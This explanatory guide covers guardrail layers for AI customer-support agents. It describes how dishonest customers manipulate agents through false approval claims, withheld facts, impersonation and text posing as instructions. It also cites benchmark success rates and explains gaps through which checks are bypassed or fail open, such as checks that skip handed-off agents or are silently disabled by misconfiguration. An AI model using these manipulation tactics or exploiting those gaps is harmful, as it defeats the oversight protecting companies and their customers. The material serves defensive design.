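# Guardrail layers and tripwires for customer-facing AI agents

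## Support agents and the customers who try to cheat them

A support agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that talks to a company's customers and can also act on their orders, payments or accounts. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, it can refund a purchase, cancel a flight or change the email address on an account, so a customer who talks it into an exception gains money or access. The company's first defence is a written policy on what the agent may grant, to whom and under which conditions. The company can also add guardrails, which are checks outside the agent's own reasoning that can stop, alter or redirect a message or an action.

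### How the agent works

Yao, Shinn and colleagues at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, introduced a simple and widely used test version of such an agent in *τ-bench* (2024). They put the policy into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the customer writes anything. When the customer writes, the model can either reply or issue a tool call, a structured request to company software that specifies details such as the order, the items and the payment method. The software runs the call and returns a result. The model reads the result and chooses again, sometimes making several calls before it replies. The customer sees only the replies.

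In the τ-bench shop, six tools only read records, to find a customer or fetch the details of an order, a product or a profile. Seven others are state-changing: they cancel an order, alter its items, address or payment method, change the customer's own address, or start a return or an exchange. Two more tools, a calculator and a transfer to a human, don't read or change any records.

A tool call can be dangerous even if it changes nothing in the shop's own records. For example, *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tests shop agents against manipulative customers, treats sending a password-reset link as a protected state-changing call because it can change who gets into the account. Calls that only read data can also do harm. In one scenario, the agent must not disclose a customer's pharmacy purchases to someone else.

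Under the policy for the τ-bench shop, the agent must first identify the customer, by email address or by name and postcode, and may help only that person in the conversation. Before any change, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. A refund for returned goods may go to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. The shop's software enforces some of the rules, and returns an error if the agent names a payment method that is not on the customer's profile. Other rules exist only as text, so a customer can break them by persuading the agent alone. For example, the benchmark's airline policy states that the booking software does not check whether a cancellation meets the conditions.

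### What dishonest customers try

The running example is an invented shop that refunds up to $300, to the original payment method, within 30 days of purchase. On day 45, a customer asks for a $240 refund on a new gift card, sent to a new email address, and says an earlier agent approved it.

The amount is within the limits, but the date and the destination are not. The agent can find the purchase date in the order record and see from the profile that the gift card and the address are new. The approval is harder to check. If the shop keeps a log of exceptions, the agent can look for an entry. Otherwise it has only the customer's word, and an honest customer who was promised a gift card by a member of staff might write exactly the same message.

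TACT-Bench has a scenario close to this one. A customer wants to return a $129.99 speaker, a gift from a friend, and presses for its value as a new gift card or store credit sent to a different email address. The account has no matching approval. Hashemi Rad and colleagues pair the scenario with four honest requests. In one, the customer takes the refund on a gift card already on file. In the other three, the account has an approval for a replacement gift card, a store credit or a merchandise credit, and the agent should issue it. Whether the agent should use its gift-card tool therefore depends on an entry in the account record. A shop could remove the tool, but then the agent would fail the honest customers.

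The benchmark has 17 such scenario families, including account recovery, trade-in disputes, missing items and expired return windows. The same tactics recur across families, and they differ in what a company could check them against.

| Kind of manipulation | What could expose it |
|---|---|
| A false fact about an order or booking | Order, delivery and booking records |
| A disqualifying fact left out | The same records, if the agent looks |
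| Claimed prior approval | A log of approvals, where one exists |
| Claimed authority, such as acting for a manager or relative | Permissions on the account, where they exist |
| A new destination for a refund | Payment methods and addresses already on file |
| Impersonating the account holder | A login or identity check |
| Persistence after a refusal | The conversation read as a whole |
| Text posing as an instruction to the model | The message itself |

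Customers can mislead a support agent by leaving out facts, a tactic that deserves more attention than it usually gets. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated dishonest customer built at IBM from several cooperating models. One model's only job was to decide which true facts to withhold. A message with a fact missing contains nothing false or odd, so only checking it against the record reveals the omission.

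Persistence means trying the other tactics in turn. The simulated customers in TACT-Bench don't know the policy, adapt to the agent's replies, and switch tactics when one fails.

### Hostile instructions and plausible lies

The last row of the table, text that poses as an instruction, differs from the rest because a reader can often recognise it without knowing anything about the order. Such text addresses the model as a model and tries to override what the company told it, which an honest customer has little reason to do. "An earlier agent approved this", by contrast, is an ordinary sentence. Whether it is a lie depends on facts outside the message, so even a very capable check cannot tell from the message alone.

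OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that for a filter that sorts incoming text into malicious and normal, catching a well-developed attack is the same problem as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the context to do it. Its example is a support worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. The employer expects customers to mislead the worker sometimes, so it limits how much any one deception can cost.

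Lies also seem to work better than crude instructions. In the airline tests by Nakash and colleagues, a stock text meant to override the model's instructions succeeded in 35% of attempts. Customers who simply asked for the forbidden thing succeeded in 42.5%, and customers who told a story built around the policy succeeded in 70%. The airline set had only 20 scenarios with four runs each, so the gap between the first two figures is six conversations and may be noise, but the gap between those and the third is too wide to be noise.

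Attacks also differ in how the text reaches the agent. The customer can type it into the chat, or someone can hide it in a document, web page or tool result that the agent reads later. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, calls these direct and indirect prompt injection. Zhang tested the direct kind with 100 scripted messages across ten service domains and found airline support the easiest to exploit. The test looked only at the agent's first reply and gave the agent no tools, so it measured what agents would agree to, not what they would pay out.

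The definition of prompt injection is not settled. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* limits the term to cases where a third party, neither the user nor the AI, plants instructions in the conversation. Under that definition, the customer with the $240 request is not injecting anything. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* uses a wider definition that covers any untrusted text meant to override the AI's instructions. A customer's message can fit that definition, but a plain lie about an approval does not.

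Hidden text can tell a plausible story, just as a customer can. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that used an email resembling routine office business and worked half the time in testing. Hidden text usually targets the assistant's own user, since most of the attacks that OpenAI sees against ChatGPT try to send private information from a conversation to an outsider. When a customer manipulates a support agent directly, the victim is usually the company, or another customer whose account the manipulator gets into. Hashemi Rad and colleagues study only direct manipulation by customers and treat the tools and the company's systems as trustworthy.

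### τ-bench and τ²-bench

Much of the evidence about support agents comes from τ-bench or tests built on it. The original benchmark simulates a shop with 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks, and an airline with 500 customers, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks. A second language model plays the customer, following a hidden brief that sets out who the customer is, what they want and what they would settle for. Yao and colleagues wrote each brief so that only one outcome is correct under the policy. The conversation can vary, but the agent passes a task only if the final state of the database matches that outcome and the agent gave the customer any information they needed.

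This scoring is fast and requires little subjective judgment, but it misses some policy violations. For example, an agent can pass after starting the correct return without first getting the customer's confirmation, even though this breaks the policy.

Yao and colleagues also measured whether an agent gets the same task right every time. They defined pass^k as the chance that k separate attempts at a task all succeed. If an agent runs a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the benchmark averages this over tasks. An agent that succeeds in three runs out of four has a pass^1 of 75%, a pass^2 of 50% and a pass^4 of zero. GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested in 2024, completed 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

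*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom company where the customer has tools too. The agent can enable roaming on a line, for example, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode on the phone. The simulated customer gets 30 tools for a mock phone, half for looking and half for changing settings. GPT-4.1 completed 34% of these tasks, compared with 74% of the shop tasks and 56% of the airline tasks. Its score rose by 18 points when the researchers removed the customer and gave the model all the tools, so much of the difficulty came from working through another person. The agent never sees the phone and depends on the customer's reports, which are meant to be truthful in this benchmark. An agent also depends on the customer's word when a customer claims an earlier approval, but that claim may be false.

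Simulated customers also make mistakes. Human annotators found errors by the customer model in 47% of the airline conversations they read, 40% of the retail conversations and 16% of the telecom conversations. The errors made the task impossible in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations, respectively. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rates to the phone tools, which leave the customer model less to improvise.

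The answer keys had faults as well. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. Some of the discarded keys required a cancellation that the policy forbids, or compensation when the conditions for it weren't met, so an agent lost points for obeying the rules. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, includes corrections, many from outside audits, to the airline, shop and telecom tasks. Older airline scores in particular deserve some caution.

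Agents have improved a great deal since. According to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, leading models now routinely pass 80% in all three of these domains on a single attempt. They do much worse in its newer banking domain, where the agent has to find the rules among 698 documents. GPT-5.5, the leader in the months after the March release, scored 37.4%. Sierra's *Hyper-𝜏-bench* calls reliable customer service "table stakes" for a model. That holds when customers don't try to cheat and the company's policy fits in a prompt. The customers in τ-bench sometimes ask for things the policy forbids (Nakash and colleagues count 20 such cases among the 50 airline tasks), but they have no plan for getting them.

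### Measuring attacks and checks

Three measures recur in research on guardrails. Attack success rate is the share of manipulation attempts that end in a forbidden outcome. Recall is the share of real violations that a particular check catches, and false alarm rate is the share of legitimate requests that the check wrongly stops.

Suppose the shop in the example receives 1,000 refund requests, 20 of them forbidden. The agent refuses 12 of these on its own and tries to pay the other 8. A check on refunds stops 6 of those 8, so its recall is 75%. The other 2 succeed, so the attack success rate is 2 out of 20, or 10%. The check also stops 49 of the 980 honest requests, a false alarm rate of 5%. When cheating is rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most of the requests a check stops are honest, as 49 of the 55 are here.

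A company wants its agent to get every conversation right, so pass^k counts only cases where the agent succeeds in all k attempts. But a dishonest customer can keep trying and needs to succeed only once, so Nakash and colleagues also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attacks works. If exactly one of four attacks works, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 100%.

They also distinguish the agent's failure from the attacker's success. If an agent botches a forbidden cancellation, it has failed at its task, but the customer has gained nothing, so they count the attack as a failure. Hashemi Rad and colleagues use a broader measure, the attack-induced failure rate. It includes every conversation in which the agent made a forbidden call, and every one in which it resisted the manipulation but then failed to complete the remaining legitimate request, such as the return to an existing gift card.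 On the same conversations, this rate can never be lower than the attack success rate, and it will often be higher.

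## How the layers fit together around one message

The shop in the last calculation had a single check, which ran before refunds. A fuller design has checks at several points between the customer's message and the refund. The information each check receives largely determines what it can stop.

### The $240 request, point by point

An input check examines what the customer writes, an action check examines a proposed tool call before it runs, and an output check examines the agent's reply before the customer receives it. The orchestrator decides which agent, fixed procedure or person handles a request.

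| Point | Receives | Can decide | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | The customer's message, sometimes earlier ones too | Pass, alter or stop | The message, perhaps altered |
| Orchestrator | The message and basic account details | Who or what takes over | The conversation |
| Agent with its policy | The conversation, the policy and tool results | Reply, look something up or propose a change | A draft reply or a tool call |
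| Action check | The proposed call and the shop's records | Allow, block or ask for approval | The call, or an explanation for the agent |
| Human approval | The proposed call and the evidence for it | Approve or reject | The decision |
| Output check | The draft reply and, ideally, the tool results | Send, alter or stop | The reply |
| Log | A record from every point above | Nothing | Evidence for later review |

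The customer on day 45 writes that an earlier agent approved a $240 refund, to be issued on a new gift card and sent to a new email address. The input check passes the message because it looks like an ordinary request and contains no text disguised as an instruction. The purchase date would reveal the customer's deception, but an input check doesn't normally receive the order record.

The orchestrator recognises a refund request and hands the conversation to the refund agent. If it hands over a summary instead, and the summary contains the phrase "an approved refund", the customer's claim looks like a fact from the company.

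The refund agent looks up the order and the customer's profile. If it follows the policy, it refuses the refund, and there is nothing for the guardrails to block. If it instead accepts the claimed approval, it issues a tool call that specifies the order, an amount of $240 and the new gift card.

The action check compares those details with the shop's records. If it uses only the call and the records, the customer's storytelling can't affect the result. The purchase is too old, the card is new and the log of exceptions has no matching entry, so the check blocks the call and sends the agent a remediation message explaining what is missing. If the shop has no log of exceptions, the check can't settle the matter this way and should refer the call to a person.

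OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of its developer documentation, describes how a run can pause for human approval. The developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the agent calls the tool, the software records an interruption instead of running the call, and gives the application a saved state. The application gets a decision from a reviewer and resumes the same run from that state, hours later if necessary. The reviewer needs the order record as well as the chat, because someone who reads only the chat has less information than the agent that believed the customer's story.

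The output check receives the draft reply after any refund has gone through, so it can't save the $240, but it can stop a false promise. For example, an agent may write that the gift card is on its way even after the action check has blocked it. An output check that also receives the tool results can catch the contradiction.

The log lets the shop find out later which layers a customer got past, though it stops nothing at the time. The tracing feature in OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026), a worked example for a private equity firm, records model calls, tool calls, handoffs and guardrail checks together. Developers may have to add some details themselves. NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ*, which covers its open-source NeMo Guardrails library, warns them not to assume that every decision comes with a reason code or policy version. If the shop later shortens its refund window to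 14 days, it will need the policy version to judge whether an old refund broke the rules.

### OpenAI's layered design

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends several specialised guardrails together, because one alone is unlikely to protect an agent well enough. It lists seven types:

- a relevance classifier, which flags off-topic questions;
- a safety classifier, which looks for attempts to override or extract the agent's instructions;
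- moderation, which flags hateful, harassing or violent messages;
- rules-based protections, such as blocklists, length limits and pattern matching;
- a filter for personal data in the agent's output;
- output validation, which checks replies against the company's brand values;
- tool safeguards, which depend on how risky each tool is.

The guide's diagram shows a message that tries to override the agent's instructions and obtain a $1,000 refund. Two small language models, a moderation service and a set of fixed rules examine the message, and the system combines their results into one verdict, safe or unsafe. If the verdict is unsafe, the system asks the customer to try again. If it is safe, a refund agent calls the refund function without any further check. The $240 request is on topic and doesn't try to override the instructions, so it would probably count as safe, and only the refund agent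 would then decide whether to pay it.

Tool safeguards, which the diagram leaves out, could fill this gap. OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as whether it can write data or only read it, whether the company can reverse its effects, which account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A high rating can trigger another check before the tool runs, or a transfer to a person. The guide also recommends human intervention when an agent exceeds a limit on retries or actions, and for sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as large refunds, until the company trusts the agent more.

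Giving each tool a single rating is rather coarse for a shop. The same refund tool can return $12 to the card that paid or send $240 to a gift card that has never been on the account. Rating each call by its amount and destination, or splitting the tool in two, would be better.

Whether a check runs can also depend on which agent it is attached to. In OpenAI's software for building agents, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final output. If a triage agent receives the message and hands it to a refund agent, an input check attached to the refund agent never runs. When one agent manages others, OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

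Companies should also be careful about copying a published configuration. The private equity example blocks messages that contain an email address or phone number before they reach the model. The τ-bench shop lets customers identify themselves by email address, so this setting would block any message in which they did.

### NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA's library applies five kinds of guardrail, called "rails", along the same path. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams*, input rails come first and can allow, alter or reject the message. If the application uses a knowledge base, retrieval rails filter the documents before they enter the prompt. Dialogue rails steer the conversation along flows the developer has written. Execution rails control which actions can run and check their inputs and results, and output rails allow, alter or reject the reply. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes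 input and output rails as the most common.

NeMo's retrieval and dialogue rails have no direct counterpart among OpenAI's seven types. A retrieval rail helps when the agent looks up its policy in documents, because a wrong or outdated page could lead it to grant something the company forbids. A dialogue rail could make every refund conversation begin with an order lookup, whatever the customer writes. Human approval isn't one of NeMo's five types, so the shop would have to arrange it separately.

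Changing a message at one step can affect every later step. Suppose an input rail masks email addresses to protect privacy. The agent then can't tell that the $240 customer has asked for delivery to a new email address, and it can't look up an honest customer by email.

For the $240 request, the execution rail matters most, but the shop has to supply the refund rule itself, for example as a custom action that looks up the purchase date. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* describes the library's newer, experimental tool rails, which check that the agent has named a permitted tool and that the call matches the tool's declared format. A $240 refund to a gift card matches that format. The format could set a maximum of $300, but it can't enforce "within 30 days of purchase", because the purchase date is in the order record, not the call. The output rails for text won't help either, because a response that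 contains only tool calls skips them.

OpenAI tells developers to combine guardrails with robust authentication and authorisation. NVIDIA recommends enforcing authentication and authorisation in the application or service that owns the protected resource. In the shop, the refund software should block any action on another customer's order, even if every guardrail has passed the request.

### What several layers add up to

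*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The usual way to estimate this is to multiply the layers' miss rates. If three layers each miss 20% of attacks and their errors are independent, all three miss 0.8% of attacks (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

Suppose that half of all attacks are plausible lies that none of the three layers can detect, and that each layer misses 20% of the other attacks. Together the layers miss every lie and 0.8% of the rest, so their overall miss rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.504, or 50.4%. A test that contained no lies would still show a miss rate of 0.8%.

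A fourth layer of the same kind would only reduce the share of attacks that get through to 50.1%. An action check that compares refunds with order records might miss 20% of all attacks, including lies. If its errors were independent of the other layers' errors, adding it would reduce the share that get through to about 10%.

Real layers often overlap partially. For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂ that examine the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that both miss as

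p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With independent errors, ρ is zero and only the product remains. If both layers miss 20% and ρ is 0.5, they miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12% together instead of 4%. The second layer still helps, but less than multiplication suggests.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured this overlap on 560 agent actions that a check should block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. The patterns missed 13.4% of the actions and one of the models missed 10.5%, but both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from multiplying their miss rates. Two models that each missed 10.5% both missed 5.2%, nearly five times the expected 1.1%, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43 in the formula above. Using models from different companies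 didn't reliably reduce the overlap.

A shop that can run two action checks should therefore probably choose a fixed rule and a model over two models. The evidence is limited because Yang found no detectable correlation between the patterns and the models but could not establish that they were independent, and no attacker adapted to the checks. A shop's rules would also compare a refund with an order record rather than match text patterns. A layer has to be effective as well as different from the others, and the patterns missed 52.9% on a set of actions from areas they weren't designed for.

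Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the whole system. When Yang added patterns for cloud services, the pattern layer's own miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new patterns caught nothing that any group of three models had missed.

One model referred 47 of the 560 actions for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. The lower figure applies only if a shop has enough staff to handle the reviews.

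False alarms add up too, because an honest request has to get past every layer. If three layers each stop 1% of honest requests, and their errors are independent, together they stop 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. That is about 29 of the 980 honest requests in the earlier example. If the layers tend to stop the same requests, the total is lower, but it can't fall below 1%.

This calculation assumes that each layer behaves the same way in combination as it does alone, which isn't always true, because one layer can change the text that the next one receives. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards around older open models and found a false-refusal rate of 83% for an assembled stack, although separate measurements had predicted 60%. They had also set several safeguards to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, but that rate didn't carry over to other harmless text. A shop's false-refusal rate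 could differ from 83%, so it needs to test the complete arrangement on its own customers' messages rather than rely on a vendor's false alarm rates for separate checks.

### When a check fails to run

Many guardrails call a language model over a network. The call may time out, the service may be down, or the program may not be able to read the answer. The developer has to decide in advance how the guardrail handles these failures. A guardrail that fails open lets the request pass, and one that fails closed refuses it.

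A developer's checks may fail open even if the developer never chose that setting. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library, a check that can't run returns the same "not triggered" signal by default as a check that found nothing wrong. OpenAI calls this default "fail-safe", although it is the riskier setting for a payment. The stricter "fail-secure" mode raises an error instead. The documentation mentions an invalid model name as one possible failure, so a typo could disable a check for every customer while the agent kept answering normally.

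NeMo Guardrails has no single rule for what happens when a check fails to work. NVIDIA advises developers to test how each required control behaves during timeouts, service errors, malformed results and outages. The tool rails fail closed, and the library can give different messages for a policy refusal and an outage, so the application can retry when that makes sense. But a misspelt tool rail name can make the library switch to an engine that doesn't run these rails, with only a warning in the log. NVIDIA offers a setting that raises an error instead. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.24 also began reporting errors in reading a content-safety model's answer, which the library had previously treated as successful checks.

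Failing closed also delays refunds for honest customers. In the earlier example of 1,000 refund requests, the check would normally stop 6 forbidden refunds that the agent tried to pay. If the check were unavailable for 2% of requests, failing open would let through about one extra forbidden payment for every 8,000 requests, while failing closed would delay refunds for about 20 honest customers in every 1,000.

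Those averages, which seem to favour failing open, hold only if outages are short and dishonest customers arrive at random. If a configuration mistake disables the check for a week, nothing behind the agent enforces the check's rules during that time. Failing closed also lets the shop hold the refund, retry the check and then pass the request to a person, rather than refuse it outright. An honest customer waits an hour, but the shop may never recover the value of a gift card that a dishonest customer has spent.

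With OpenAI's risk factors as a guide, the shop might choose these settings:

| Step | Risk | If the check doesn't run |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an identified customer's own order | Low | Continue and log the failure |
| Refund within the rules to the original payment method | Medium | Hold, retry, then ask a person |
| Refund to a new gift card | High | Hold until a person approves |
| Send a password-reset link to a new address | High | Hold until a person has verified the customer |
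| Disclose pharmacy purchases | High | Refuse until the identity check works |

The check on an order lookup can usually fail open because the lookup changes nothing and the action check still runs before any money moves. That holds only if the action check is working, and one outage can disable both checks if they depend on the same model service. Lookups of pharmacy purchases are an exception because the shop can't take back a disclosure.

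Human approval can fail too if the reviewer is away or the queue is too long. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed when a review times out or becomes unavailable. The same rule suits the $240 refund, so the agent should not issue it if no reviewer responds.

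## Classifiers that screen what the customer writes

A shop that screens incoming messages usually checks for questions unrelated to its business, attempts to override the agent's instructions, personal data, abuse, and signs of fraud. Developers build these checks by writing pattern rules, training a small classifier to score each message, or asking a language model to judge the message against a written policy.

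Companies often combine commercial filters with their own checks. The bank NatWest has a support agent that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments and passes each to the right team. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's input checks. A commercial filter from Amazon screens for harmful and manipulative text, and the bank's own checks block requests for products outside the agent's remit, attempts to probe internal processes, and messages that aren't in English.

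### Pattern rules

A pattern rule checks the raw text for a fixed pattern, such as digits formatted like a card number. Somebody writes the pattern by hand, so the rule needs no training. It runs as ordinary code, typically within a few milliseconds, and there is no model call to pay for.

OpenAI's *Contains PII* describes a check in the company's Guardrails library that uses rules to detect personal data. The check standardises the characters in the message, then searches for email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and similar items. Depending on a setting, it either replaces each match with a placeholder and lets the message through, or blocks the message.

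Rules work well for data with a fixed format and badly for almost everything else. OpenAI's pattern for people's names matched any two capitalised words, including "New York", and its general pattern for national registration numbers matched any two consecutive words. The company dropped both from the default list because of false alarms, which were worst in languages other than English. A rule against manipulation would have the same problem. If the shop blocked every message containing "already approved", it would also block messages from customers whose refunds staff had approved.

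### Small trained classifiers

A trained classifier also takes text, but returns a number between 0 and 1. A small language model converts the message into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a final layer turns that list into a probability p that the message is an attack. To train it, developers collect messages with a label y, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless message, and adjust the model to reduce the loss

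−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

If the classifier gives an attack a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives the same attack 0.1, the loss is 2.3, so training pushes hardest on confident mistakes. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, trained a detector this way at the security company Zscaler. ("Jailbreak" is the usual word for an attempt to talk a model out of its restrictions.)

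These models are small enough for a company to run on its own hardware, so it pays mostly for the machine rather than for each message. Meta built its Prompt Guard models to detect prompt injection. The version of Prompt Guard 2 tested in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) has about 279 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) puts the typical time limit for a check that runs before the main model at under 50 milliseconds.

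The less obvious drawback of a trained classifier is the need to retrain it. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs for customer-facing agents at Uber. The trained classifier did well on the agents in its training data but worse on new agents and on agents whose permitted tasks had changed. Another design matched each message to the most similar stored examples of allowed and forbidden requests. It was the fastest, but it needed a separate collection of examples for each agent and coped poorly with requests unlike any of its examples.

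### Models that judge a message against a policy

The third approach goes back to Llama Guard, a language model Meta released in 2023. It was trained to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe based on a fixed list of harms, such as violence and self-harm. Such a list doesn't include a shop's own rules.

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained guard models to check conversations against whatever policy a company supplies. They began with about 500 handwritten rules, including bans on discounts and time limits on returns, and used language models to expand these to 5,000. They combined the rules into 40,000 policies and generated conversations in which an agent followed or broke them. They had GPT-4o label each conversation one rule at a time, because general models judge single rules best. They then trained the guard models to judge conversations against whole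 policies.

On 543 test conversations with new rules, their largest model reached an F1 score of 73%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are violations) and recall. WildGuard and NemoGuard, two guard models built around fixed harm categories, scored 21% and 24%. The models had to judge whether the agent had broken the policy, so the scores measure how well they apply business rules, not how well they spot a dishonest customer.

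A guard model may not follow a new policy pasted into its prompt. *SingGuard* (2026) describes training the model on the same content under different rules, with the correct label recomputed each time, so that it can't succeed by memorising which topics are usually forbidden. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models also take a policy at run time. In an internal test that applied several policies, the larger model was right 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*. The much larger gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%.

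A company can also use a general model without training it. In an online shop example from OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts*, the developer lists order status, returns, shipping and product questions as the permitted topics. The model reads this list and the customer's message, then returns a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. The library's check for override attempts, described in OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, works similarly but has a built-in definition of an attack. A third check, described in OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, examines tool calls and their results, not what the customer writes.

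The wording of the policy strongly affects what the classifier catches. Mozilla.ai's tutorial *Customer Service Policy Guardrail* recommends a policy of no more than 500 words, with specific rules about what to allow and what to reject, and examples where possible. Nobody can list every irrelevant question in advance, and Pal and colleagues found that a list of permitted tasks worked far better than a list of forbidden ones. Their model caught 14.5% of requests outside an agent's job with only the forbidden list, 83.3% with the permitted list, and 93.5% after one round of corrections.

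Delay varies widely between models. OpenAI's override check takes a median of 1.5 seconds with its default model, gpt-4.1-mini, 3 seconds with gpt-4.1 and 7.4 seconds with gpt-5. The library can hide some of this delay by running the check, which OpenAI assigns to the "input" stage, in parallel with the agent's own model call. Leaving out the check's written explanation cuts the median delay by 40% on average. Specialised guard models are much faster. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), one with a billion parameters took a median of 20.5 milliseconds, while two with eight billion took 63 and 243 milliseconds.

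Uber's guard produces a single token, allow or block. About 93% of its input is the same instructions every time, so the system stores the results of processing them and processes only the new part. On one accelerator chip, the median delay was 19 to 25 milliseconds, excluding network time.

Companies that use OpenAI's library pay OpenAI for every model call a check makes. In a sample result, one check used 1,234 input tokens and 56 output tokens, and the input count grows as the conversation gets longer. The charges are small at first. Mozilla.ai estimates that its whole tutorial, including the tests, costs 5 to 10 cents to run.

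### From a score to a decision

The check needs a threshold to act on a score. With a threshold of 0.7, it flags messages that score 0.7 or more and passes the rest. The TypeScript version of OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* suggests starting at 0.7, raising the threshold to 0.8 or 0.9 if the check flags too many harmless messages, and lowering it towards 0.6 to catch subtler attempts. When a language model is the judge, it generates the score itself, and messages that score 0.7 may not be attacks 70% of the time.

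Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also stops more honest customers. Researchers plot this trade-off as a curve, with the false alarm rate along the bottom and recall up the side. Each threshold gives one point. A good check's curve climbs steeply near the left edge because the check catches most attacks while stopping few honest messages. A check that guesses at random follows the diagonal, where recall equals the false alarm rate.

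The area under this curve, or AUC, is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless message. It is 1 for a perfect check and 0.5 for a useless one. A check with a high AUC can still perform badly as shipped. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Prompt Guard 2 had an AUC of 0.93 but caught only 13.6% of attacks at its default threshold. It ranked messages well, but the threshold was too high for that data.

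OpenAI's own results show why the left edge of the ROC curve, where false alarms are rare, deserves the most attention. The company tested its override check on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. At a false alarm rate of 1%, gpt-4.1 caught every attack and gpt-5 caught 99.7%, but the default model, gpt-4.1-mini, caught none despite a respectable AUC of 0.928.

That zero makes the default model look worse than it is. OpenAI also reports that the model has 96.8% precision at 90% recall. In a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless conversations, this means about 3 false alarms for every 90 attacks caught, or a false alarm rate of roughly 3%. At 95% recall, its precision drops to 50%, the same as flagging every conversation. So the default model seems to have one useful setting, at about 90% recall and 3% false alarms, with little room to adjust it in either direction. Whether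 3% is acceptable depends on how rare attacks are and how much harm each mistake does.

### Current results, and what inflates them

The results below come from different tests on different material, so they can't be used to rank the checks. Two of the tests use text that an agent might get from sources other than the customer, where the attacks differ from a customer's direct requests. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested classifiers on retrieved documents, and *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a Llama model as judge on hidden instructions mixed with harmless prompts.

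| Check | Test material | Recall | False alarm rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 as override check | 4,000 conversations | 100% | 1% | OpenAI |
| gpt-4.1-mini, the default | The same | About 90% | About 3% | Calculated from OpenAI |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B with a revised list of permitted tasks | Messages and replies for four kinds of agent | 97.0% of attacks, 93.5% of out-of-scope requests | 3.6% | Pal and colleagues |
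| ProtectAI's classifier | Retrieved documents | 88.8% | 7.0% | *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* |
| Prompt Guard | The same | 90.0% | 69.0% | *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* |
| A Llama model as judge, four wordings | 10,054 prompts | 11% to 93% | 1.4% to 18.9% | *When Benchmarks Lie* |

Prompt Guard's 69% false alarm rate came from documents containing ordinary how-to text. Without the user's question, the classifier couldn't tell a harmless instruction from a planted one. Customers give instructions too ("cancel the second item and use my other card"), so their messages could also trigger false alarms, though the rate may differ. In the last row, only the wording of the judge's instructions changed. A company that edits its guard prompt should therefore test it again, as it would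 a new check.

Very low false alarm rates often come from tests that resemble the training data. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) makes this point about a classifier with 98.5% accuracy and 0.5% false alarms on 465 records. OpenAI's test has a milder version of the problem. Its harmless half consists of conversations generated from prompts labelled as neither hostile nor harmful, so it probably includes few angry customers arguing about a refund.

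Harmless messages that contain suspicious words are harder to classify. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite guard model wrongly flagged 1.8% of such prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's false alarm rate rose from zero to 3.5% (four prompts), and ShieldGemma's stayed at zero. COGNIT-Guard reports that an untuned classifier wrongly flagged 35.7% of legitimate legal and compliance questions.

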